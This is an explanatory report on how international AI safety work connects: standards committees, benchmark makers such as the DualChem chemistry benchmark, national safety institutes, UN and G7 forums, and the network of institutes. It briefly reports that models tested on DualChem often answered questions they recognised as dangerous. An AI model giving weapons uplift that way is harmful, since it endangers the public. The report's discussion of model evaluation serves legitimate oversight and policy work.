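# Connecting international AI safety work: standards, benchmarks and safety institutes

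## What do standards bodies, benchmark makers and safety institutes do?

In international AI safety work, governments, companies and researchers from many countries try to find out what harm advanced AI could cause and agree on ways to prevent it. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A few companies build these models and sell them worldwide, so a weakness that testers find in one country matters in others too.

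Three kinds of organisation do much of the technical work. Standards bodies write down agreed requirements and methods. Benchmark makers build fixed sets of tasks, with a scoring rule, for comparing models. Safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The three differ in who funds them, who has a say and whether anyone must act on the results, which makes it hard for them to use one another's work.

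### Standards bodies

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements or methods for common use, agreed through a recognised process. The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created in 2017. Both are private organisations made up of national delegations with equal votes, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains, and both earn money by selling their standards, most of which are behind a paywall. Employers usually pay for the time experts spend drafting the standards. In November 2024 the leaders of SC 42's working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

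SC 42 had published 6 standards by December 2020, according to ISO, and 45 by spring 2026, according to the catalogue in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. Some standards fix terminology, some describe how an organisation should manage its processes, some set out how to measure or test a product, and some let systems connect. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* found that, as of 2024, standards bodies had concentrated on terminology, had begun to turn to management, and had more to do on measurement and testing. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is SC 42's standard for managing AI inside an organisation, so a company can follow it without anyone having measured what its models can do.

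Standards are voluntary until lawmakers refer to them, which the EU does systematically. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the joint AI committee of two European standards organisations, writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. Its members are the national standards bodies of European countries. A standard becomes a harmonised standard once the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows it is then legally presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers.

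### Benchmark makers

Nobody has to approve a benchmark. A university group can write one on a research grant and publish it with a paper, and developers may soon be quoting scores on it. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, spread this way. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and academic researchers, is closer to a standards body because its members develop tests together in working groups. It first became known for tests of computing speed and later added AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots. ISO also lists it as a formal liaison to SC 42, along with the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

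Commercial firms also build benchmarks, sometimes with a government partner. Benchmarks have no legal force of their own, whoever makes them. A benchmark matters as long as developers keep quoting its scores in their announcements and buyers keep using them to choose between products.

### Safety institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a research organisation inside the government. It reports funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. It tests leading models before their public release and gives away software, including Inspect, a tool for running evaluations (planned tests of what a model can do or tends to do). In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

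Its American counterpart sits in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. It also began as an AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government had by then adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence, a choice some experts called more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The center's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, helping industry write voluntary standards, and representing American interests abroad against "burdensome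 and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The centre does this with very little money. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that it was allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre does have access to companies' models. In May 2026, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and said that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

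Most institutes can only advise. Kore and Dhawan stress in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that they do not certify any system as safe. In Britain and America, they test unreleased models because developers have agreed to let them. The EU's AI Office does similar technical work but is also a regulator. It can request information from companies and impose sanctions on them, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site.

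### From a worry to a decision

If the work of these bodies were joined together, it would form a chain that starts with a worry about some harm. Experts turn that worry into a definition of what to measure, and a benchmark maker builds a test for it. A test protocol then sets out how to run the test, and a standard turns one tester's protocol into a common one. The next step is conformity assessment, which means checking and attesting that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. Finally, somebody decides whether to release, buy or restrict a model.

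Policy experts often describe a shorter chain that leaves out measurement. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April 2026 dialogue in which one participant described a sequence from public debate to principles, regulation, standards, and then assurance and certification. That sequence fits products that engineers already know how to test. For frontier models, measurement is the unsettled part, and benchmark makers and institutes work on it.

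The data company Scale AI worked with the US centre to build a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, out of concern that a chatbot might help someone make a chemical weapon. Scale had asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described the benchmark in October 2026.

The next step was to decide what to measure. Scale's researchers were interested in "uplift", the help that a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. To measure this, a benchmark maker needs people who understand the danger to explain who the attacker is, what he lacks, and which kind of help would let him succeed. Governments hold much of that knowledge, and some of it is classified. Without it, the benchmark maker measures whatever is easy to measure, and the test loses construct validity,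 the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. DualChem has some of this problem. On its 600 questions, models were right about half the time, and the best model about 67% of the time. A model that answers chemistry questions well may give a novice a good deal of uplift, but the score alone does not show whether a novice could carry out the work with the model's help.

Experts selected DualChem's questions, evaluators at doctoral level reviewed them, and Scale kept the data private so that no model could have seen it in training. Once questions circulate, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and scores rise without any change in the ability the test was meant to measure. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions.

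A benchmark also needs a protocol. Testers have to settle which version of the model they are testing, what tools it has, how many attempts it gets and whether its safeguards are on. NIST noted in May that developers often give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. A score from such a model shows what it is capable of, while a score from the public product shows what an ordinary user could get out of it. Anyone who compares the two without knowing the settings may draw the wrong conclusion. In November 2026 the US centre addressed protocols for testing uplift in a draft released for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Other countries don't have to use it.

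A protocol has to reach a standards body to become a shared method, and this is the step most likely to fail. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* observes that SC 42 works on proposals from its members rather than setting its own agenda. A good protocol therefore remains an institute's guidance unless a national delegation proposes it. The drafters need a text that will stay unchanged for some years, and evidence that the method works when others use it. The institute needs the agreement of many countries, which it cannot secure alone. If nobody brings the protocol to the standards body, each institute and company keeps its own method.

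Safety institutes have some links with standards bodies. NIST runs a consortium of more than 280 organisations, and one of the consortium's task groups is to write "zero drafts" of testing standards for private-sector standards bodies to develop, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. The UK institute contributes to SC 42, according to *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. However, ISO records a formal liaison with MLCommons but with none of the national institutes.

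An assessor, in turn, needs a standard with requirements that a product can pass or fail, and the public needs some reason to trust the assessor. A standard that recommends "appropriate testing" gives the assessor little to check beyond paperwork. Even if the standard is precise, people who don't know the assessors have little reason to trust their certificates unless someone has confirmed that the assessors are competent. Tanner and colleagues report that Singapore's government matched companies with independent testers in a trial programme, and that strong demand led it to add an accreditation scheme for the testers.

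The last step falls to whoever has the power to act on the results. They need a threshold beyond which a model is not sold, or is sold only to approved customers. DualChem has no such threshold. Its most striking finding was that models which recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases, but developers have no obligation under the benchmark to respond. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that analysing the results and making the policy decisions was the government's job. Associated Press reporters compared AI testing with car safety, where one federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national standards. In AI, separate organisations handle these steps, and most have no obligations to one another.

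### Three meanings of fragmentation

People who call AI safety work fragmented may be complaining about any of three things, and each calls for a different remedy.

One complaint is that there are too many forums. The report discussed at the April dialogue sorts governance instruments into layers, from abstract to concrete, and by its count the number of layers grew from eight in 2020 to 15 in 2025. Tanner and colleagues write that participants broadly agreed the number of instruments was not in itself the problem, since any search for shared norms produces some sprawl. The burden falls on those who cannot afford to attend every forum. Some participants noted that ISO's process is hard for civil society and small organisations to enter.

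Another problem is that the rules differ between governments. The Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations discussion forum, says that local priorities lead to different requirements, which are likely to create friction. A company may have to file similar reports with several governments, each with its own definitions and scope. A crosswalk, which is a table showing which requirements of one framework correspond to which of another, can help the company reuse its work. Making all the rules identical is riskier, because governments may be able to agree only on the weakest version.

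The third is that test results can't be compared. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave Associated Press reporters the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking exists would pass the agent, while one who reads through every step might find a serious mistake, so the two could report different results for the same agent on the same task. Merging forums or adopting identical laws would not settle that disagreement.

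Participants in the April dialogue thought that divergence came mostly from differences in language and infrastructure, and that the underlying goals were largely shared. This is plausible for test results but less so for rules, because the US centre's mandate includes resisting foreign regulation and ensuring American "dominance" of international standards.

### Interoperability and compatibility

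Writers usually call the solution "interoperability", but they use the word loosely. The European Commission's framework for digital public services divides interoperability into four layers: legal, organisational, semantic and technical. The World Bank's *Interoperability frameworks* uses the same four for identity systems. The technical layer lets machines exchange data, and the semantic layer ensures that both sides give the data the same meaning. *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) also applies the word to both regulation and technology. Tech Policy Press' *Interoperability in AI Governance* cites a definition from a UN-linked expert network that includes tools, activities and agreed ways to communicate. This definition is broad enough to cover almost any cooperation.

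One participant in the April dialogue proposed a narrower, more helpful use of "interoperability", applying it only to the technical and semantic layers. For organisations and laws, the participant suggested aiming for compatibility, where distinct rules coexist and each country keeps its policy. The United Nations lists "interoperability and compatibility" of governance approaches as a theme for its discussions on AI.

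When two institutes test the same model, their work is interoperable if each can open the other's result files and both count the same behaviour as a refusal. Engineers can settle such matters, and countries have little reason to want their own answers. Whether a developer must hand over the results, and whether a bad result keeps the model off the market, are political questions. The EU can answer them with binding duties and the United States with voluntary agreements, and the two systems remain compatible as long as a developer can satisfy both, ideally with one set of tests. Tanner and colleagues note the danger that officials will confuse technical and political questions, either by presenting a contested policy choice as a technical necessity or by mistaking a technical constraint for settled policy.

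## Why do international AI safety discussions fail to connect?

Most international discussion of AI safety takes place in the six settings below. They differ in who may take part, what their founders asked them to do, and whether anyone else has to use their results.

| Forum | Members | Mandate | Output | Formal links to other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits: Bletchley (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025), New Delhi (2026) | Governments, companies and researchers that the host invites | No lasting one; each host sets the agenda | Non-binding declarations; the International AI Safety Report, which first appeared at Seoul | No permanent ones; other bodies hold meetings alongside |
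| G7 Hiroshima process (2023) | The G7 countries; companies and other organisations may file reports | A voluntary code of conduct, which each year's G7 presidency can promote or neglect | Code of Conduct with 11 actions; reports from companies | The OECD runs the reporting framework at the G7's request |
| UN scientific panel (2025) | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Three-year terms; reviews research without prescribing policy | An annual report and shorter thematic briefs | Must present its report at the Global Dialogue |
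| UN Global Dialogue (2025) | All 193 UN member states, with companies, academics and civil society | A yearly discussion of up to two days, without negotiation and without military AI | A summary by the two co-chairs | Hears the UN panel's report; contributes to a UN review in September 2027 |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency | Governments, companies and researchers | Technical standards; the yearly AI for Good summit | Standards, work on benchmarking, co-chairs' statements | Shares the Global Dialogue's secretariat with UNESCO and two UN offices |
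| Unofficial expert dialogues | Scientists and policy specialists, by invitation | None | Statements and anonymised summaries | None |

International AI safety forums have few formal links, and much of the connection between them comes from shared people and coordinated meeting dates. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the International AI Safety Report and also co-chairs the UN panel. Ministers from the Global Partnership on AI, a group of countries that works through the OECD, met alongside India's February 2026 summit, according to the co-chairs' statement from GPAI (2026). Three days earlier, the OECD and a Japanese ministry had held a session in New Delhi on the Hiroshima framework, according to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. These arrangements reduce travel for delegates, but they don't oblige one forum to take up another's work.

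### "Safety" has several meanings

Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) reports that there was no global consensus on what AI safety is, how to measure it or how to achieve it. Canada, the United States, Britain and the EU all started from risk and individual rights, but they defined levels of risk differently and placed different duties on developers. China defined the risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. A chatbot that discusses a political subject banned in China might therefore fail a Chinese safety test and pass a British one, even if the testers made no mistakes.

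The International AI Safety Report avoided the problem by not imposing a single definition of safety. Scientists from 30 countries, including China and Saudi Arabia, contributed to its interim edition of May 2024, apparently working by consensus. They described what researchers knew about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and where researchers were uncertain.

Summit organisers have found it harder to leave the question open because they have to write an agenda. *Breaking Down AI Safety* (Hung, 2025) describes how the summits took in more and more subjects, from catastrophic risk to bias, inequality and privacy. Speakers raised valid but largely unrelated concerns, and each received less attention. Hung proposes separate tracks for separate risks, which would then report their conclusions to the larger meeting. People in a narrower session would probably understand each other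 better. But, as Hung partly concedes, the tracks would add meetings for delegations that can barely cover the existing ones.

At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, leaders agreed to a declaration on children's safety online. They promised chatbots that adapt their language to the user's age, and joint action against AI-generated child abuse material. Safety institutes mostly test whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. Both subjects are called AI safety, but an institute's chemical weapon results don't help an official decide how a chatbot should speak to a ten-year-old.

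Some officials dismiss existential risk from AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, called it an "ideological fixation" at the UN Security Council in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Other governments repeatedly raised such risks at the same meeting.

The UN's own consultation showed a different split, between governments and most other groups. Before the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, the UN asked governments, organisations and individuals what the meeting should cover, and received 1,532 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the UN's announcement as reported in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The submissions came from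 whoever chose to write, so the ranking doesn't measure world opinion.

A government can care about safety and still put other goals first. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) writes in its preliminary report that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A government has little use for an agreed way of testing models if nobody there can test them. Capacity-building would not necessarily fill that gap. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that set up the Dialogue, uses "capacity" to mean mainly access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills, and a country could receive all of these and still have no one able to run an evaluation.

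### Mandates and memberships do not match

The forums also work on different timescales. A summit's host sets its agenda once, while the G7 presidency rotates every year and UN panel members serve for three years. The Global Dialogue's future is less clear.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, the series of closed expert discussions that also produced the April dialogue. Participants said that the Dialogue had a mandate to convene only once more, while the panel had three years. The United Nations calls the Dialogue a recurring annual mechanism. The resolution partly supports both accounts. It says that the Dialogue will meet annually, but it fixes venues only for 2026 and 2027. The General Assembly will decide whether to continue the Dialogue when it reviews the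 Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. The Assembly can also decide the panel's future at that review, due in September 2027, so the panel is less secure than its members' three-year terms suggest.

This uncertainty matters to anyone who might build on the UN's work. In late 2026, a standards committee or safety institute planning a project around the Dialogue could count on only one more session.

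Founders also gave the forums different jobs. The UN panel reviews existing research and does not test models. Both it and the Dialogue must exclude military uses of AI, although some of what safety institutes test, such as help with cyberattacks, is closely related to those uses. The ITU writes technical standards and runs a large public summit. At its July 2026 summit, it held a workshop on benchmarking, and a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation resources. Tanner and colleagues' account of that month gives no indication of an established process for bringing the workshop's results into the Global Dialogue, which had ended in the same city the day before.

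Membership is a harder problem, because no forum both includes the countries that build frontier models and has the power to commit them. The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The G7 includes the United States but not China. The UN includes both, but American officials want little from it. At the Security Council, Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, and the United States stayed away from the Dialogue's launch the next day. It did take part at working level in Geneva in 2026, where a White House adviser spoke about adoption and growth. China backs the UN process and is also setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which no Western country has joined.

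CSIS describes another disagreement, over who should represent science on the panel. Many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit, while many governments in the Global South stressed the right of states to shape the panel. The resolution was a compromise. Experts apply through an open call and serve in a personal capacity, but the General Assembly appoints them, with attention to geographical balance and no more than two members from any country.

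As a result, two Americans and two Chinese scientists sit on the panel and helped produce the report. Their work connects countries whose governments seldom agree on AI policy, but it does not commit either government to anything. Under the report's disclaimer, panel members need not endorse every point in it.

### No forum has to use another's work

Even where forums share members, the links between them are mostly invitations. The resolution "encourages" UN agencies to consider what the panel and Dialogue produce. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) suggests that the summary of ITU's own governance dialogue "could provide a valuable input" to the Global Dialogue. The Global Dialogue's organisers were free to ignore that summary, though it came out of a meeting that drew people from around 170 countries, according to *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar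 and Bouverot, 2025).

Two cases show where the hand-off between forums fails. Each began with a definite obligation or request, which most forums lack.

#### The Hiroshima framework and the G7 leaders

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. By the end of October they had issued a set of principles and a Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, according to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research group. The Code was voluntary, and the G7 has no permanent staff to check who follows it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 therefore asked the OECD to design a way to monitor it, as the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains.

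This first hand-off worked. The OECD wrote a questionnaire around the Code's 11 actions, tested it and launched it in February 2025. Organisations answer questions about how they assess and manage risks, report incidents and share information. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the first round, which the OECD analysed in a study of how developers manage risk. Because the questions concern practices and policies, the answers let readers compare how companies organise their safety work but don't provide comparable test scores.

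The OECD launched a streamlined version 2.0 of its reporting framework in Paris on 28 May 2026. It wanted reports from smaller firms, and from organisations that deploy or provide AI as well as those that develop it (OECD, 2026). Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports that G7 digital ministers, meeting in the same city, welcomed the new version. They also said that France would start discussions with the OECD and with members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together national safety institutes. In principle, this connected the reporting framework with the people who test models.

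The leaders met at Évian less than three weeks later and adopted nine declarations. According to Tanner and colleagues, none mentioned the Hiroshima process. Yet the leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents, a topic on which the framework already asks companies to report. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta attended a working lunch, where the leaders could have asked them to file reports. Instead, the companies' proposal for a standards body attracted attention.

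It is hard to say how much harm the omission did. The OECD runs the framework whether or not leaders mention it, the ministers had just endorsed it, and CAIDP still lists France among the presidencies that reaffirmed the process. But CAIDP's list for earlier years includes the leaders' summits at Apulia in 2024 and Kananaskis in 2025, so Évian was a step back. A company asked to fill in a voluntary questionnaire will want to know who cares about the answers, and the G7's leaders were the obvious people to tell it.

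#### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN linked its new scientific panel on AI to a regular policy dialogue from the start. In 2024 a UN advisory body recommended creating both, with the dialogue drawing on the panel's expertise. The General Assembly created them by consensus in August 2025 and required the panel to present its annual report at each dialogue. The report was to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

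In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the panel describes evaluation methods as underdeveloped and the institutions that could independently assess capabilities and risks as still "embryonic". UN News (2026) notes in its summary that companies carry out many safety assessments of their own technology. The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may receive it only when it is too late.

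Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend any policies. They argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's role as a source of evidence, and the "non-prescriptive" rule gave them little freedom to make any. There is a good case for the rule, because governments that disagree about regulation can accept the same statement of facts, and scientists from rival countries can sign it. The drawback is that someone else must work out what to do about the findings.

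The Dialogue does not do this either. According to the UN, the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum" and ends each session with a summary by the co-chairs, so that every country can take part on an equal footing. Nobody has to approve the summary or act on it. A finding can therefore pass from the panel to the Dialogue, as the resolution requires, without any government having to respond to it.

Timing further weakened the connection in the first year. The UN used written submissions to shape the Dialogue's agenda, but it closed the call for them on 30 April, two months before the panel's report appeared, so contributors could not draw on the report. Delegations had five days to read it before its presentation in Geneva.

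Delegations from 163 countries attended the dialogue, including more than 60 ministers. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of emerging convergence that the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later listed: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation among existing initiatives. None dealt with how to test advanced models, although the panel had reported that testing methods were weak and most groups outside government had put safety first.

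The programme did include a session called the "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which speakers compared the work of different initiatives. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes it as the start of a lasting arrangement to link existing bodies without creating a world regulator. Chatham House also warns that such an arrangement could add to the fragmentation if handled badly. The UN describes the session more modestly, as one segment of the meeting.

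The panel's findings still have one route to a text that governments agree on. The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The co-chairs must also hold consultations to reach "common understandings" on priorities, and these understandings go to the September 2027 review. In the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), Joris de Mooij urges the co-chairs to let the panel's science guide the consultations. He also notes that the first co-chairs admitted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

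If the co-chairs follow his advice, governments could at least agree that better evaluation methods are a priority. But safety institutes, benchmark makers and standards bodies would still have to do the work, and none of them take instructions from the Dialogue.

### Few can attend everything

A diplomat following AI governance in summer 2026 would have needed to track the G7 in Évian in mid-June, an American-led summit in Washington the following week, three UN events in Geneva in early July and a conference in Shanghai from 17 July. The Geneva events overlapped: the Global Dialogue ran on 6 and 7 July, the ITU's summit from 7 to 10 July, and a UN forum on the information society from 6 to 10 July. The Dialogue sometimes ran two thematic discussions at once, and it had 59 side events.

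A large foreign ministry can send a team to such a week, but a delegation of two has to choose which sessions to attend. Its members may miss the technical session where they would have learned what a safety institute needs from them. Thirty of the UN's 193 member states sent no delegation to Geneva, although the meeting was meant to give every country a seat.

The General Assembly provided little money. It told the UN to support both bodies from existing resources and encouraged donors to pay for travel from developing countries. The UN's website names four contributors to the first Dialogue: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry.

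There is some evidence that poorer countries can attend in large numbers. Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025) reports that the organisers of the ITU's governance dialogue in July 2025 counted over 9,000 participants, up from 1,500 a year earlier, and said that 76% came from developing countries. Holding events back to back in one city probably helps. But attending an event is different from helping to draft a framework. When it announced the Global Dialogue, the UN acknowledged that countries with advanced AI industries had shaped most of the existing frameworks, and that the countries most exposed to the consequences had had the least say.

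Overlapping requirements create another problem for small companies and public bodies. Participants in the April dialogue complained that organisations spend their energy reconciling these requirements instead of improving the practices they cover. A large developer has a compliance department for this work, while a hospital buying an AI system may have one employee who does it part-time.

### Is the disagreement mostly about wording?

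Some experts would find this account too pessimistic. Tanner and colleagues report that one speaker at the April dialogue distinguished real divergence from apparent divergence, which arises when governments move in the same direction at different speeds. This fits the participants' wider view that some sprawl is normal and that most of the divergence is in language.

The International AI Safety Report is good evidence for this. Participants in the July dialogue saw the forums' lists of risks converging, partly because that report and the UN panel's share many items, including job disruption, biological risks, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. They noted that the International AI Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law. They also discussed California's SB 53, a law whose public reporting rules draw on the same report. California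 and New York have since coordinated how they define an AI incident.

The dialogue's rules keep speakers anonymous, so readers cannot tell how well placed they were to judge Chinese law. If they were right, a document that no government had to use has reached lawmakers in two rival countries. This suggests that a clear text can spread without a formal link if it is ready when legislators need one.

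If the differences were only in wording and pace, shared definitions should remove most of them, and forums should use more of each other's work over time. This seems a fair expectation for terminology. At the Geneva Dialogue, Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which Chatham House takes to mean common terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and evaluation methods that work in several languages. Technical staff could do most of this, and Chatham House thinks they could do it even while relations between the great powers get worse.

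The Hiroshima case is harder to explain in this way, because the same seven governments already had a common vocabulary and a common position. They had a shared text and a working questionnaire, but their leaders stopped mentioning the Hiroshima process.

A glossary also would not decide whether capacity-building or safety should come first, or persuade the United States that a global body should have a say over AI. Governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The counter-view is therefore persuasive about definitions and lists of risks, but not about priorities and authority, which determine whether anyone acts on a test result.

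### Mapping the instruments

Where existing documents already agree in substance, a guide to how they connect may be more useful than another document. *Decoding AI Governance*, the report discussed at the April dialogue, is a draft of such a guide. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society, published it with Microsoft and asked for comments. Microsoft has an interest in the outcome because it must deal with many of the rules involved. The report contains three tools, each of which builds on the one before.

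The AI Governance Stack has layers, with declarations of shared values at the top, legislation in the middle and detailed industry standards at the bottom. The AI Governance Map turns the stack into a grid. Its rows are the layers, and its columns are subjects such as transparency or safety, taken from the OECD's AI Principles and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The transparency column might contain several laws but no technical standard that explains how to comply with them. Filling that gap would be a sensible first task for a standards body.

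"Anchors and hooks" describe how instruments on the grid relate. An anchor provides the foundation for other efforts, and a hook builds from an anchor to another layer or subject. The Hiroshima reporting framework is an anchor for instruments on identifying and managing risks, but it can also serve as a hook when someone connects it to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. A company that has answered the Hiroshima questions could then see which answers might also help it comply in Europe. The drafters believe that governance can be coherent in this way even if governments never adopt the same rules.

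The rise from eight layers to 15 shows that governance has become more varied. It does not show how many instruments exist, since a layer can hold any number of them. The count also depends on how the drafters divide the layers, and the organisers of the April dialogue asked participants which ones they would add or merge. Other counts are also imprecise. In describing the same report, the UN panel's summary mentions "dozens" of governance instruments, UN News more than 40 frameworks and guidelines, and Chatham House over 40 types of instrument.

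Participants in the April dialogue welcomed the tools but also criticised them. They worried about "anchor inflation", where so many documents count as foundational that the label no longer helps a newcomer decide where to begin. They thought the OECD's AI Principles and its definition of AI came closest to being an anchor for everyone. They also wanted a map that someone keeps up to date, because the landscape can change within a week. For heavily regulated sectors such as health care and finance, they wanted a separate view.

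Another criticism was that organisations do not keep the roles shown on a map. A safety institute may begin by looking out for new risks and later move towards enforcement. A layer may also work differently in practice than its designers intended. People using a map that assumes fixed roles would then contact the wrong organisation.

A more basic limitation is that a line between two instruments does not show whether anyone uses the connection. The Hiroshima framework is the draft's example of an anchor, and its place on the map would have been the same the day before Évian and the day after. Participants asked for the mapping to record which measures reduce risk. The UN panel plans a brief on how effective governance instruments are, which may supply some of the evidence.

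For the near term, they suggested combining resources the OECD already has. Its Policy Navigator covers policies in more than 80 countries, its catalogue of tools lists standards, benchmarks and evaluation software, and the Hiroshima reports describe what companies do. If these were arranged by the stack's layers, the maker of a new benchmark could look up which laws and standards it might be useful for.

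## What has the network of safety institutes agreed?

Unlike the forums described so far, the safety institutes test AI models. Since 2024 they have had their own forum, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its members have agreed on how to run one common kind of test, but not on what should happen when a test finds something dangerous.

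### From "safety" to "measurement"

Governments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety and to link their new institutes. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* commits both countries to an international network and to developing AI safety standards. The American institute launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

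The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member of the network or of the G7.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and dropped "safety" from the network's name. Britain became coordinator and has led the work on shared guidance in 2026. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the group's "evolving priorities" and the need for measurement to keep pace with the technology. The government also argued that people must trust AI before they will adopt it, and that adoption brings jobs and business growth.

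The British and American institutes had removed "safety" from their names earlier that year. NIST later did the same with its consortium of outside organisations. NIST said the new name and focus would help it carry out President Trump's AI action plan, according to The National (2026). MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the American institute as continuing its core mission under a new name.

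The Network can be defended in a similar way, because a good measurement of whether a model can help with a cyberattack is useful whatever the testers call themselves. The worry is about which measurements the Network will put first, since a test designed to reassure buyers may not measure the same things as one designed to find dangers. The British announcement was mostly about trust and adoption, but the members' later agreements are better evidence of the Network's priorities than its name is.

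### Members with different powers

Neither the British nor the American institute can compel a developer to hand over a model. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, eight large developers agreed to let the UK institute check their models before release, but the institute then had trouble getting access to them, according to the Canadian news outlet The Logic.

The American centre openly pursues national interests in the Network. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the centre takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for US interests there. Other members no doubt pursue their own interests too.

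The White House may also be taking closer control of the centre. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* repeated a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to the national cyber director and to Michael Kratsios, the adviser who had told the UN that he dismissed existential risk from AI. The report relied on unnamed officials, and the government had not confirmed it.

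The Network still has "AI" in its name, but even vocabulary now separates its American member from the other nine. The order that introduced "Super Intelligence" directs federal agencies not to acknowledge the term "AI" "in any applicable setting", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Scientists already use "superintelligence" for something else, an AI that outperforms people at every mental task.

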